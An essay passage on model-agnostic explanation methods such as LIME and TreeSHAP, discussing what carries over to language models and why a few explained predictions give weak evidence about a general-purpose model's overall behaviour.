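In 2016 Ribeiro and colleagues expected a model-agnostic method to explain classifiers that did not yet exist. For classifiers in the ordinary sense, they were largely right about access, since researchers can score the sections of an annual report with GPT-5.2 without knowing how the model works. Researchers can also still use different units from the model's own, such as sections instead of the tokens GPT-5.2 processes. TreeSHAP works only on tree-based models, so a bank that replaces its decision trees with a language model loses TreeSHAP's speed and exactness.

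The additive form has held up less well because words often interact. Users also now have to choose a number to represent a written answer before they can explain it.

The largest loss concerns trust in the model as a whole, which Ribeiro and colleagues hoped to build by explaining a small, varied set of predictions. Ten photographs were enough to make most students suspect the classifier of wolves and huskies, because it had one task and used the same cue throughout. A language model may both assess loans and write software, and explanations of ten loan decisions are very weak evidence about the software it writes. They may not even be good evidence about its other loan decisions, if it responds differently to a phrase that none of the ten letters contained.
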